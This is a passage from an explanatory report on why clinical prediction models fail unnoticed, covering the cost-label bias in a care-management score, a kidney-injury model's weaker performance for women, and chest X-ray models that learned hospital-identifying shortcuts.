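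If the label caused the gap, changing only the label should shrink the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

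| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last, while the other measures changed by less than five percentage points. The model trained on chronic conditions found almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost. A health system that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost very little by switching to the chronic-conditions model, though a model trained on avoidable cost would have worked better than either.

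*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) applied a statistical test to the same case and found evidence that it was possible to reduce the racial disparity without making predictions of illness less accurate. The test could not establish the same for predictions of cost.

When a model predicts a stand-in for the outcome that people care about, adding an input can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. It happens if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the added input is associated with a higher value of the stand-in and a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse.

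Suppose two patients each cost $8,000 last year, and one lives far from the hospital. Distance discourages visits, so the distant patient was probably sicker to have cost as much. That patient will probably also make fewer visits next year and cost less than the other. Adding distance to the model would improve its cost predictions while moving the sicker patient down the list. A developer who checked only the cost predictions would keep the new input.

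### What changed after 2019

Optum ran its own check on national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, a much larger sample than the original. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was an experiment on Optum's data, and the paper described a better product only as a future goal.

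On the day the study appeared in *Science*, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, asking it to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, the company replied that the researchers had found the model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers had found this, but health systems were using Impact Pro to find patients with complex health needs, and UnitedHealth did not address how well it did that. Epic could similarly defend its first sepsis model by saying that it predicted billing codes.

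Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that sells competing models, tested two of its own products on Medicare data and found no indication of racial bias under the *Science* paper's definition. Both products use diagnoses and were built for Medicare patients, whereas most patients in the *Science* paper's sample had commercial insurance. The test is weak evidence because Milliman was evaluating its own products, and it does not contradict the findings about a different model. It suggests that the size of the problem may vary between products.

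Four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate's finance committee, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He added that developers often still describe models that predict cost as predicting "health risks" or "health needs". He did not name the products or say how many hospitals use them in his written testimony, so it does not show whether Optum changed Impact Pro.

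In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case using artificial patient records that the original team had generated from the real ones and released. Their work checks and extends the original analysis but does not replicate it on new patients. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. It predicted 0.78 too few for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of patient-years, and too many for healthier patients. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the average prediction was 1.35 conditions when patients had an average of 1.36.

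Overall, the score underestimated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.65 more than it did for White patients. Part of this gap arose because Black patients were more often in a group whose illness the score underestimated regardless of race (49% of Black patient-years, compared with 33% of White). The rest was a difference between otherwise similar patients. Within that group, the score still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Correcting the score for all very sick patients would therefore have removed only part of the racial gap.

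Modenesi and colleagues also trained two otherwise identical models, one to predict cost and the other to predict chronic conditions. The racial gap was about 0.60 conditions in the cost model and 0.13 in the chronic-conditions model. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error that a check by race would have missed. That difference was only 0.11 in the commercial score, so two models that both predict cost can make quite different errors.

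### Finding a wrong label

An explanation of one patient's score might have listed earlier costs, diagnoses and medicines, all plausible reasons for offering extra care. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) uses this case to argue that people need to understand the social conditions behind the data as well as the model. Someone who could read the whole formula would still need to know that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients to recognize the error.

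Knowing the label would have helped more, because a doctor who learned that "risk" meant future spending could at least have asked whose spending was unusually low. In his testimony, Obermeyer proposed that developers state exactly what their models predict, and that public health programmes pay only for models that pass tests on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. A company could undergo these tests without publishing its formula. Obermeyer has an interest in such testing because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which offers it as a free, philanthropically funded service.

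Checking a label may not require many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a tool called AEquity on 1,024 patient records from this case, about 3% of those available. It reports that the tool could identify which of three labels (total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions) was least biased. But someone still has to suspect the original label and supply an alternative. The audit by Modenesi and colleagues worked only because the released data included a count of each patient's chronic conditions. Comparing the scores with costs alone would not have revealed the problem.

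## A kidney-injury model trained almost entirely on men

The care-management score failed Black patients because its label was cost. A well-known model of acute kidney injury had a label much closer to what doctors care about. Researchers worried instead about its training data, because 94% of the patients were men.

Acute kidney injury is a rapid loss of kidney function that complicates 10–20% of hospital admissions. Doctors usually detect it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys don't clear it properly. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that creatinine can take 24 to 48 hours to rise after kidney function falls. A model that gave two days' notice could let doctors adjust doses or stop drugs that harm the kidneys before the damage was done.

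### Two days' notice for veterans

In 2019 DeepMind, a Google company, published a model in *Nature* that estimated a hospital patient's chance of kidney injury in the next 48 hours, updated every six hours. It was a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's history in order and updates its prediction as new entries arrive. DeepMind trained and tested it on the records of 703,782 US veterans. Its AUROC was 0.92, compared with between 0.7 and 0.8 for most earlier models.

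The model predicted 55.8% of all episodes of kidney injury, and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one (a PPV of about 33%). Roughly half of the false alerts were for patients who had kidney injury during the same stay but outside the 48-hour window, so not all of them would have wasted a doctor's time.

DeepMind's own results already showed that the model caught 56.0% of men's episodes and 44.8% of women's. This gap could appear even if the model ranked women as accurately as men, because women in veterans' hospitals develop kidney injury less often. A well-calibrated model would tend to give them lower scores, so a single alert threshold would catch fewer of their episodes. Finding out whether the model worked worse for women meant measuring AUROC and calibration separately for each sex.

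### Rebuilding the model

Cao, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (2022). Cao describes the study in full in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024). The team could not test DeepMind's model itself because DeepMind had not released it and the veterans' health system had not put it into use.

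They had to rebuild it on the health system's own computers, which lacked the processors needed to train a neural network efficiently. So they approximated a simpler model that DeepMind had also tested, made of gradient-boosted trees like the second Epic sepsis model. DeepMind's version had an AUROC of 0.89, and the rebuilt one had 0.82. The rebuilt model used 1,467 inputs instead of 3,599 and left out billing codes. The code for kidney cancer had been one of DeepMind's most useful inputs, possibly because it identifies patients who are about to have a kidney removed. The results below therefore come from a weaker approximation of the DeepMind model, and the original might have done better or worse for women.

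The team trained the model on veterans from 118 hospitals. They tested it on 55,746 other veterans, of whom 3,119 were women, and on 99,248 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, half of them by women. Doctors grade kidney injury by how far creatinine rises above the patient's usual level. In stage 1 it rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times that level, in stage 2 to two or three times, and in stage 3 to more than three times (or to 4.0 mg/dL or above). The AUROCs were:

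| Injury in the next 48 hours | Veterans, women | Veterans, men | Michigan, women | Michigan, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any stage | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Dialysis | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The model performed worse for women in both places, but mainly at stage 3. For injury of any stage in Michigan, it ranked patients by risk slightly more accurately among women than among men. A hospital that checked only the first row would have concluded that the model worked well at a new site and performed about equally for both sexes.

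The overall figure for veterans would not have helped either, because there were too few women to lower it much. For stage 3 injury, it was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for men alone.

Calibration showed a similar pattern. The team sorted predictions into ten risk bands and compared the average prediction in each band with the share of patients who developed the injury. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

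| Injury in the next 48 hours | Veterans, women | Veterans, men | Michigan, women | Michigan, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any stage | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Dialysis | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

These errors look tiny because the model makes a prediction every six hours and injury seldom follows any one of them. Stage 3 injury followed 0.21% of the predictions for female veterans, so an error of 0.10 percentage points is about half their true risk. For male veterans, the error was about a tenth of their true risk. The model also overestimated female veterans' risk of injury of any stage. In Michigan, it overestimated risk at every stage, and more so for women. Some of the difference between male and female veterans could be noise, since this measure of error tends to be higher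 in small groups.

### Why too few women could cause this

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the patients in the data. Suppose one possible rule has an average error of 10 for men and 20 for women, and a second has 11 for men and 12 for women. With 94 men and 6 women, the first rule has a total error of 1,060 and the second 1,106, so training picks the first. With 50 of each, the totals are 1,500 and 1,150, so training picks the second.

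A model can avoid this trade-off by learning separate rules for each sex, and the rebuilt model had sex as an input. But it would have needed enough examples of injury in women, and only 94 women in the whole veterans' sample developed stage 3 injury, compared with 2,150 men. About two-thirds of the patients went into the training set, so the model had perhaps 60 such women to learn from.

If this was the whole problem, more women should fix it. Cao and colleagues had set aside 40% of Michigan's stays for this purpose. They kept the original 160 rounds of trees and continued training on Michigan's patients, half of them women, which added ten more. For stage 3 injury or worse, the AUROCs changed as follows:

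| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, original model | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Michigan, updated model | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Veterans, original model | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| Veterans, updated model | 0.691 | 0.828 |

In Michigan, the update helped both sexes and roughly halved the gap between them. It also raised the AUROC for stage 2 injury or worse from 0.66 to 0.82, although the AUROC for dialysis fell from 0.96 to 0.93. Calibration errors for stage 3 shrank more for men than for women, so the update did not equalize every measure.

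The gap remained among veterans and, if anything, grew slightly. Cao concludes that the shortage of women in the training data cannot be the only cause.

### What else could be wrong

That conclusion is right about women in general but less certain for female veterans. The ten new rounds of trees were trained on data from women in Michigan, so the model had still learned from only about 60 female veterans with severe injury. If kidney injury looks different in female veterans' records, data from other women may not help much. Training on several more years of female veterans' records would test this directly.

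Cao and colleagues checked whether differences between the two groups of women affected the model's performance. The Michigan women were on average three years younger than the female veterans, more often White (81% against 59%) and more likely to have heart failure (23% against 6.5%). The team drew a sample of the Michigan women that matched the veterans on average age and on the shares who were White, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The updated model's AUROC for stage 3 injury in this sample was 0.856, almost the same as for all the Michigan women and far above the 0.691 for female veterans.

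So those four characteristics don't seem to explain the gap. But the matching was fairly crude, because security rules kept the two sets of records apart and the team could match only averages and percentages, not individual patients. The veterans' diagnoses also came from the year before admission, while Michigan's came from the current stay, which may account for some of the difference in heart failure.

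Cao thinks, by elimination, that differences in care are the likelier cause. This is plausible because, as with sepsis, both the model's inputs and its label depend on what clinicians do. A laboratory measures creatinine only when someone orders the test. If doctors tested some women less often, the model would have older information about them, and the records would show their injuries late or not at all. The label also depends on an estimate of the patient's usual creatinine level, and Bakhit and colleagues point out that different ways of estimating it change who counts as injured and when. But the study did not measure whether veterans' hospitals tested or treated women differently, so this remains a hypothesis.

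Chance could also have exaggerated the gap among veterans. The test set contained a fifth of the veterans, so the figure of 0.71 is probably based on about 20 women with stage 3 injury. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 0.77, is well below the men's, but it probably understates the uncertainty because it treats every six-hour prediction as a separate observation, when several in a row can come from the same woman. The Michigan gap is much more certain because it is based on hundreds of women with severe injury.

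The results by race are another reason to doubt that small numbers alone explain the model's poorer performance for women. Cao found no loss of performance for Black patients and suggests that this may be because they made up a fifth of the veterans. Veterans whose race was recorded as "other" made up only 8% of the sample, not much more than the women's 6%, but the model ranked their risk of stage 3 injury more accurately than that of White veterans (0.87 against 0.82). A model can work well for a small group if the patterns that predict injury in the majority also hold for that group.

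Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) reached a related conclusion in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, though they did not look at sex. They tested a kidney-injury model across six US health systems and attributed its loss of performance to differences in risk factors between the populations. A model trained on plenty of women at one hospital could still work badly for women at another.

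### Kidney-injury models since then

Newer models also tend to lose accuracy when used outside the setting where they were developed. Bakhit and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, published since 2021, of models that predict kidney injury 24 or 48 hours ahead. Seven of the studies reported AUROCs for the original patients and for patients from another hospital or a later period.

| Patients | Original AUROC | AUROC elsewhere or later |
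| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care, Taiwan | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Hospital inpatients, one Chinese hospital | 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Hospital inpatients, several Chinese hospitals | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Intensive care, United States | 0.88 | 0.82 and 0.84 |
| Intensive care, China, United States and Netherlands | 0.86 | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| Intensive care, China and United States | 0.72 | 0.58 and 0.80 |
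| Children, China | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In five of the seven, no outside result beat the original one. The children's model did slightly better elsewhere, but on only 462 patients. The widest drop was in Taiwan, from 0.911 to 0.760 at the worst of four hospitals. The review's text instead singles out the model in the sixth row, which fell from 0.720 to 0.577, not far from guessing, in one American database but rose to 0.798 in a Chinese hospital.

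A drop in performance is common but not inevitable. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score for Acute Kidney Injury*, tested a model on about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals and found similarly high AUROCs inside and outside the hospital that supplied its training data. It is also hard to predict which models will keep their performance. *Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury* pooled 150 models and found that geographical region was the only factor linked to the wide variation in their results.

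Epic also sells a kidney-injury model. Mass General Brigham's *Commercial AI Tool Moderately Successful at Predicting Hospitalization-Related Kidney Injury* reports on a test of it at the Boston-area health system that also examined the company's sepsis model. The kidney-injury model's AUROC was 0.76, below Epic's own estimates, and it identified low-risk patients better than high-risk ones.

Few of these studies could have detected the problem that Cao and colleagues found. Only two of the 13 in the review formally assessed calibration, and none assessed it separately in women. The veterans' results suggest that good overall figures are weak evidence of good calibration in women.

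As with the sepsis models, a model with a high AUROC can still produce an unmanageable number of alerts. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* simulated continuous monitoring with three neural networks, using 157,323 admissions from three hospital databases. With the network that had the highest AUROC, 0.961, staff would have had to evaluate between 18 and 564 patients to find one true case, depending on the setting. With another network, which had an AUROC of 0.924, they would have had to evaluate only about two.

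Even accurate warnings may not help patients. In a randomised trial cited by Bakhit and colleagues, alerts about kidney injury that had already begun did not help patients overall and may have harmed them at some hospitals. Earlier warnings give doctors more time to act, but none of the 13 studies tested whether they improve patients' outcomes.

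## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The kidney-injury model used measurements and codes that staff had chosen to record. A chest X-ray model processes the whole image, including traces of the scanner, the patient's position and any lettering in the corner. If one of these correlates with the disease in the training data, the model can use it as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the disease. Researchers built most of the models described here for research, not patient care, so they could run tests that owners of commercial software seldom allow.

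### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
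| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| X-rays with pneumonia | 1,353 | 14,515 | 39 |
| Pneumonia rate | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate is so high partly because most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a case whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

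The team trained convolutional neural networks, which are commonly used for images, on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They then measured the networks' AUROC on X-rays not used in training.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

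Each model trained on X-rays from a single hospital did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but with only 39 cases there, the study could have missed a moderate drop.

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same mixture, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, about the same as the single-hospital models. Something about mixing the two sets of patients made the task easier.

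### Scoring well without looking at the lungs

The explanation is in where the two kinds of X-ray came from. The percentages in this table are shares of each column.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 (91.5%) | 27,881 (20.1%) |
| NIH | 1,353 (8.5%) | 110,767 (79.9%) |
| Total | 15,868 | 138,648 |

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Its AUROC depends on how it ranks random pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. There are three possibilities:

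- The X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. This happens in 0.915 × 0.799, or 73.1%, of pairs, and the model ranks them correctly.
- Both are from the same hospital. This happens in 25.2% of pairs. The scores tie, which counts as half right.
- The X-ray with pneumonia is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai. This happens in 1.7% of pairs, and the model ranks them wrongly.

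The AUROC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this rule on their test images. That is higher than either single-hospital model achieved at its own hospital, although the rule can't distinguish between any two patients at the same hospital.

Similar arithmetic reproduces the joint model's AUROC of 0.931. Suppose the model always ranks a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia above an NIH X-ray without it, and ranks pairs from the same hospital only as well as it did at that hospital alone. The first kind of pair makes up 73.1% of all pairs, while both X-rays come from Mount Sinai in 18.4% and from NIH in 6.8%. The AUROC would then be about 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or 0.93.

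The inflated figure would mislead anyone estimating false alarms at a single hospital. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia in the combined NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, the joint model correctly cleared 71% of those without pneumonia. When the team reset the threshold to catch about 95% at each site separately, the model correctly cleared 23% at NIH, 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% in Indiana.

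### Evidence that the network used the hospital

A network can use an X-ray's hospital of origin in its predictions only if it can identify that hospital, which turned out to be easy. A network trained to do so was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%).

To test whether pneumonia models used this, the researchers drew five samples that differed in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals, and kept other things as equal as they could. Each sample had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

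| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its training hospitals. As the rates diverged, the model performed better on new images from the training hospitals but no better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are too imprecise to prove that performance there got worse, but the gap between Indiana and the training hospitals was statistically significant in every sample except the balanced one. This pattern is the study's strongest evidence for a shortcut, because a difference in image quality or in the patients' other illnesses would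 have been present in all five samples.

Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 test images, all taken with portable machines. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive lettering. They noticed these differences only when they looked through the images.

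### Hip fractures and the choice of scanner

Several of the same researchers then examined how well a model could perform using such details within one health system. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, the models could identify the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00, whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79, and the fracture itself with an AUROC of 0.78.

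Details of how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, department and priority, predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image made no measurable difference. This makes sense if staff send patients with suspected fractures to particular machines or mark their orders as urgent.

The team then retested the model on all 207 X-rays with fractures, each paired with an X-ray from a patient who had no fracture but was similar in various other ways. If the model was detecting broken bones, this matching should have made little difference.

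| How the comparison patients were chosen | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital details | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. Many researchers would have checked only for age and sex, and would have found nothing wrong.

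The conclusion is limited because this model was crude. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network built for everyday photographs and summarised the output in ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, which may therefore have kept little detail about the bone. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture model from Australia by Gale and co-workers, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model first zoomed in on the hip joint, kept a much sharper image and was trained on many more fractures. The test was also less demanding, because the Australian records contained fewer details to match on.

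This kind of shortcut can mislead a doctor even when the score is accurate on average. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the model triples its estimate because it detects the scanner that staff use for people who have fallen. A doctor who knows about the fall and assumes the score reflects only the bone will triple the odds again. The researchers simulated this double counting with a formula that treated the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that combined everything properly. The loss was small, but no doctors took part in the simulation.

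### COVID-19 models trained on separate sources

At Mount Sinai and NIH, the hospital an X-ray came from strongly predicted pneumonia. In many early studies of COVID-19, the source of an X-ray predicted the diagnosis perfectly, because every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) calls this worst-case confounding. A model that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 1.

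The team trained its own models by following published methods, using two sets of data:

| | Positive images | Negative images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 408, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from NIH |
| Second set | 1,596, from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in the same region |

The first set copied the approach of the published studies. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, so any change in radiology since then could also separate the two groups. The researchers expected the second set to offer fewer shortcuts because its images came from one region.

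Models trained on either set had AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from that set. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUROCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on the other set, depending on which set the models were trained on. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half or more of their apparent advantage over guessing. Simpler models showed the same drop, as did models tested with stricter labels, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The result with stricter labels makes it less likely that the drop came from patients whose infection did not show in their lungs.

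Even the 0.76 may overstate the models' performance. In both datasets, patients with COVID-19 tended to be positioned differently from other patients, so a model could still use position as a clue at new hospitals. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation alone may not expose a shortcut.

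A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a clearer example. Doctors treat it by putting a drain in the chest, which shows up on later X-rays. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an experiment by Oakden-Rayner and co-workers in which a network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Such a model could pass a test at any hospital that uses drains, but it would do worst on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

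DeGrave thinks hospitals rarely or never used the COVID-19 models to treat patients, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Several hospitals installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

### What heat maps and generated images contributed

Zech and colleagues made heat maps for the network that identified the hospital, not for the pneumonia model. They divided each X-ray into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, the network could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average. The corners were especially informative, and maps of single images highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The maps showed how the network could recognise the hospital, and the experiment with different pneumonia rates showed that recognising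 it affected diagnoses.

DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps of the disease models. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted places where radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19: the left and right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The map for one positive X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm.

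The generated images showed a wider range of features that the models might have relied on. The team trained one network to redraw negative X-rays until another network could no longer distinguish them from positive ones, and trained a second pair to do the reverse. Converting a redrawn image back had to reproduce the original, which discouraged needless changes. Comparing the images before and after redrawing showed how the two collections differed. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

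This method finds every difference between the collections, including some that a disease model may not use. The team therefore tested the disease models on the redrawn images, and the models' answers usually changed. The models must have relied largely on features that the redrawing had altered, but the test could not show how much each feature mattered.

Editing one feature at a time gave a clearer indication of what the model relied on. In one example, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative patient's predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive patient's stayed at about 99%, so the marker was not the only feature the model used. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect than swapping the markers. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised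 the prediction, but only to about 1%.

The heat maps gave the team good guesses about the shortcut, but the team had suspected one before making any maps because they knew how earlier researchers had assembled the data. They could also compare images across hospitals. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

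A clinician usually sees one X-ray at a time, from one hospital. If the heat map highlights a marker in the corner, the clinician may object, but every X-ray in the building has the same marker, so there is nothing to compare it with. If the map highlights the lungs, the model appears to be working properly. But that area may also contain the grain of a particular scanner, since most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source. As Abgrall and colleagues note, a heat map can show which part of an image a model uses, but not what information the model takes from it.

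In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested by computer whether heat maps could pick out individual errors. They trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a network reported, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image.

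In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings reported by one network were wrong. Keeping the half it was most confident in reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heat maps reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by heat map was slightly worse than keeping every finding (64.8% wrong, compared with 63.6%). Combining heat maps with confidence at the training hospital and applying the result at other hospitals gave no useful improvement for either network. A radiologist might notice more in a heat map than whether it covers the chest, so experiments with clinicians are needed to show whether the maps help them. Chapagai and colleagues did find that the maps changed between hospitals, which could help a team that monitors many images at once.

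### Newer imaging models

Many recent models start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on many images and then adapt to particular tasks. Training on more images has not removed information about the hospital from these models. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using their internal representations of chest X-rays could identify the scanner's manufacturer (out of 15) with 86% accuracy and the institution (out of 37) with 47% accuracy. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), models for tissue slides mostly grouped images by scanner when they should have grouped them by specimen.

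But *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about the hospital without using it for a diagnosis. The evidence that models do use it is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, by fitting simple classifiers to its image features. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a far smaller gap than in the older experiment. The model's confidence rose at a late stage of processing, which earlier work had linked to shortcuts in one part of an image. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a shortcut, but they also found that three of five X-rays they inspected had drains despite being labelled as drain-free, so the comparison is unreliable.

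A threshold chosen at one hospital can fail at another even when the model still ranks patients well. In the test by Chapagai and colleagues, one network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose in Hanoi, probably because radiologists had labelled those images more carefully. But with the threshold chosen at NIH, the network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked those patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82.

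Developers can look for shortcuts before they train a disease model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to separate positive from negative COVID-19 X-rays using a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one succeeds, a disease model could use the same property. An audit with these networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

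Collecting better data can also help. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia experiment suggests that this is not enough, because NIH and Mount Sinai each supplied both kinds and the shortcut disappeared only when their pneumonia rates were equal.

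Another approach is to generate X-rays that break the link between the disease and the clue. *RoentMod* (2025) used software to add one finding at a time to real X-rays and included the results in training. This corrected most of the shortcuts tested, although the model still diagnosed pneumonia too often in X-rays with an added lung mass. The training also made the model less likely to report a disease when another was present, because each generated image contained only one added finding.

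## Why clinicians could not see the failures in the scores

The four kinds of model had different faults. The first Epic sepsis model relied partly on what doctors had already ordered, and the care-management score predicted cost. The kidney-injury model was less accurate about severe injury in women, and the X-ray models recognised which hospital an image came from. Clinicians routinely used only the sepsis and care-management models, but anyone using any of the four would have seen plausible scores, one patient at a time. It is very hard to infer a model's fault from such scores, and most of the reasons below would still apply if the formula were printed beside each score.

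### Missed patients and wrong probabilities

The software prompts staff to check a patient only when it issues an alert. Staff who treat someone for sepsis may notice that it never warned them, but one miss is weak evidence of a failing model, since even a model with 80% sensitivity misses one septic patient in five. To estimate sensitivity, someone has to identify all the patients who had the illness and look up their earlier scores. Following up every alert is not enough, because that leaves out patients who had the illness but never triggered one.

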